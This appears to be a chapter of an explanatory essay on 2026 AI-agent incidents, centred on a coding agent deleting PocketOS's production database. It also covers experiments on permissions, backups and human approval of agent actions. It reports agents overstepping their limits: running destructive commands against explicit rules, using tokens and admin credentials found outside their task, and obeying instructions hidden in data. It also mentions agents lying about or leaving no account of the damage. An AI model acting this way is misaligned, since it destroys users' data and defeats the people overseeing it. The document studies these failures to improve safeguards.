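An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without having any permissions. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, including a six-hour one that stopped customers from checking out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI's help. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton, the company's explanation was that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information. If that information came from an AI tool, the tool caused harm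 because a person trusted it, much as the treatment-planning program in Panama did.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, described what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company stored its data with Railway, a hosting firm.

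1. The agent was working in "staging", a copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
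4. The token turned out to work for every operation on the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the volume.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway's programming interface carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume's backups were stored on the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to those too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. The project's rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user asked.

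The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

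### What would each barrier have changed?

A token with least privilege, in this case one that could only change domains, would have stopped this deletion because Railway would have rejected the command. Crane says every token had full power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab says that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. These restrictions limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. If PocketOS needed the token for its live service's domains, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

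**A confirmation step** might have worked, depending on who had to confirm and what they saw. An agent can easily type a volume's name into a box, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. But a message reading "Delete the staging volume?" would have repeated the agent's mistake, and a busy owner might well have agreed. If Railway's own system had written the message and included the fact that a live service was using the volume, the owner would have been much less likely to approve the deletion by accident.

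A delay of even an hour before deletion would have saved the data, because Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but not one made through its programming interface. The company had documented this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replies that deletion through the programming interface is immediate and permanent. Because the interface worked as documented, its lack of a delay is closer to a requirements error than a coding error. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface too.

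**A nightly backup on another system** would have limited the permanent loss to about a day of bookings, though it would not have prevented the deletion, and the rental companies could still have had a difficult Saturday. Railway kept its own disaster backups off-site, but neither Crane nor the agent seems to have known that these could be used to restore the data.

PocketOS had relied mainly on written instructions to the agent, which neither blocked the error nor limited the loss.

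### Permissions and backups under test

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared some of these barriers experimentally in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They created live and staging data for an imaginary shop and marked some of the records to measure losses.

In the first part of the study, scripts made 22 kinds of mistake on four database systems, with no AI involved. The minimum backup setup in the vendors' documentation restored the marked records every time they were lost.

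In the second part, six small AI models worked on tasks in nine database systems across 9,468 trials. The prompts sounded ordinary but contained a hazard. One was a request to clean up staging because it was full of junk from old tests. In some trials the agent had broad default permissions, and in others it had least-privilege permissions that mostly prevented it from deleting whole tables.

Least privilege helped less than the PocketOS case might suggest. It eliminated losses of original records on two systems but hardly changed them on four others. Agents could still delete individual rows, as many applications require, so they could still delete the wrong ones. On those four systems, a third to a little over half of the losses came from agents obeying an instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data. The researchers did this analysis after seeing their first results, so it is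 less reliable than a planned test.

The study also reproduced a step from the PocketOS accident. The researchers left an administrator's login details in a table, and agents used them in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the system had refused one of their actions. One model used them in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw them. These models were far less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so their rates don't apply to the leading agents. Still, a permission limit is weaker when an agent can easily find a login that bypasses it.

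With the same broad permissions, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss also varied by model, from 3 per cent for the best to 17 per cent for the worst. That range is about as wide as the one between database systems. A company can therefore reduce its losses with a better agent as well as with better barriers. However, in at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns first.

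### Other losses

PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club all recovered their data. Kaya and colleagues describe how a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's live database and automatic backups in February 2026. The organisation recovered the data a day later from a copy that AWS's support staff held.

Some later victims were less lucky. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the surviving raw footage (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly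 deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 public reports of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses up to September 2026. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. That proportion is high because an agent's mistake rarely becomes public unless it causes harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't supply failure rates, since it doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble.

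The damage often spreads beyond the agent's assigned work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in which agents harmed files. Overwriting accounted for 44 per cent of the harmful operations, deletion for 39 per cent and leaked secrets for 17 per cent. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project. Restricting an agent to its project folder would address many of those cases with few drawbacks, although some projects need files from elsewhere.

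### Bug, user error or misalignment?

The people involved described the three main incidents in different ways, but the remedies were similar:

| Incident | Explanation | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Masad called the deletion "unacceptable"; Lemkin said AI lying was "as much a feature as a bug" | Separate live and development databases, better rollback |
| Kiro | Amazon called it "user error, not AI error" | Peer review for access to live systems, staff training |
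| PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed the agent's reading of its task and an overly broad token | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the programming interface |

None of these explanations uses the word "misalignment", but what Replit's and Cursor's agents did fits the definition of misalignment, because they acted against their users' explicit instructions. The deletion by Kiro probably fits too, unless an engineer knowingly agreed to it. All three also count as bugs in the broad sense. The Swedish broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" for its lost season, which is reasonable if someone gave the agent more access than it needed.

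The label made no difference to the harm in any of these cases, because the data or service was already gone when people began to argue about the cause. A label could still affect the next accident by influencing what companies fix. Amazon might have responded to "user error" by only telling its engineers to be more careful, but it also added a second reviewer. Replit, Amazon and Railway all made changes that would help whether the next mistake came from a model, an ordinary program or a tired engineer.

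### How well do people check an agent's actions?

Peer review and confirmation steps work only if people notice the mistakes. The employee in the invoice example was assumed to catch 99 of every 100 errors, but people who approve agents' actions seem to catch far fewer.

To compare manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

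The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own data at stake, so people may be more careful at work. Real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. But they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of them may prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

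Participants in another experiment were more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up refused 142 of the 238 that overstepped its task, or about 60 per cent. The experiment also tested rules that people wrote in advance for what an agent may do. In the initial sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing actions one at a time. Writing a good permission policy is evidently hard for ordinary users, which is a problem for any plan that relies on them to apply least privilege.

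The two experiments used different tasks, so they can't show why one group refused so many more actions than the other. Even at the better rate, 40 times as many errors would get through as with the employee in the invoice example.

Fatigue is probably part of the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving requests out of habit or pressure to finish, rather than because they trust the agent more. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. The study suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on the ones that can't.

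Watching an agent and interrupting it can also fail, for a different reason: the agent may act faster than the user can respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at that rate, about 466 files a second. If the rate was steady, a user who took ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost more than 4,600 files. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds was optimistic, but the pilots did have a few seconds in which a response could help. At PocketOS, one command did all the damage, so no one could have limited it by stopping the agent partway through.

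Automated checks can keep up with an agent and don't get tired. Anthropic says auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs in Anthropic's own systems. Auto mode also caught Claude trying to use a role with full control of an account when it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing. But a check that misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands will eventually miss one that matters, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Judging by Anthropic's own experiment, that can work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read what they approve.

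### Data, money and injury

People lost data, money and working time in these accidents, but none is known to have injured anyone. This is the main limit of comparing them with the Therac-25 and MCAS. The difference also affects which safeguards work, because a backup can restore a database but can't undo a radiation overdose. Equipment that can injure people needs a safeguard that acts before the harm occurs, such as the Therac-20's protective circuits.

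Machine-learned software already controls some dangerous equipment, including Waymo's cars. Kumar and colleagues' registry covers autonomous machines as well as agents built on generative AI. Its totals imply that a machine without generative AI acted in 44 of the records, and that 43 of those involved real harm of some kind.

Anthropic's sample of actions by customers' language-model agents includes one group that involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, and another that involved responding to fires. Claude rated the chemical work 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. The autonomy score suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic can't tell whether actions like these were real or simulated. The company expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common.

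An agent might hurt someone without controlling any equipment. The car-rental companies could reconstruct many of their bookings from payment records while they waited for Railway. If an agent deleted a hospital's allergy records in the same way, a doctor might give a patient a drug the patient is allergic to before anyone restored the backup.
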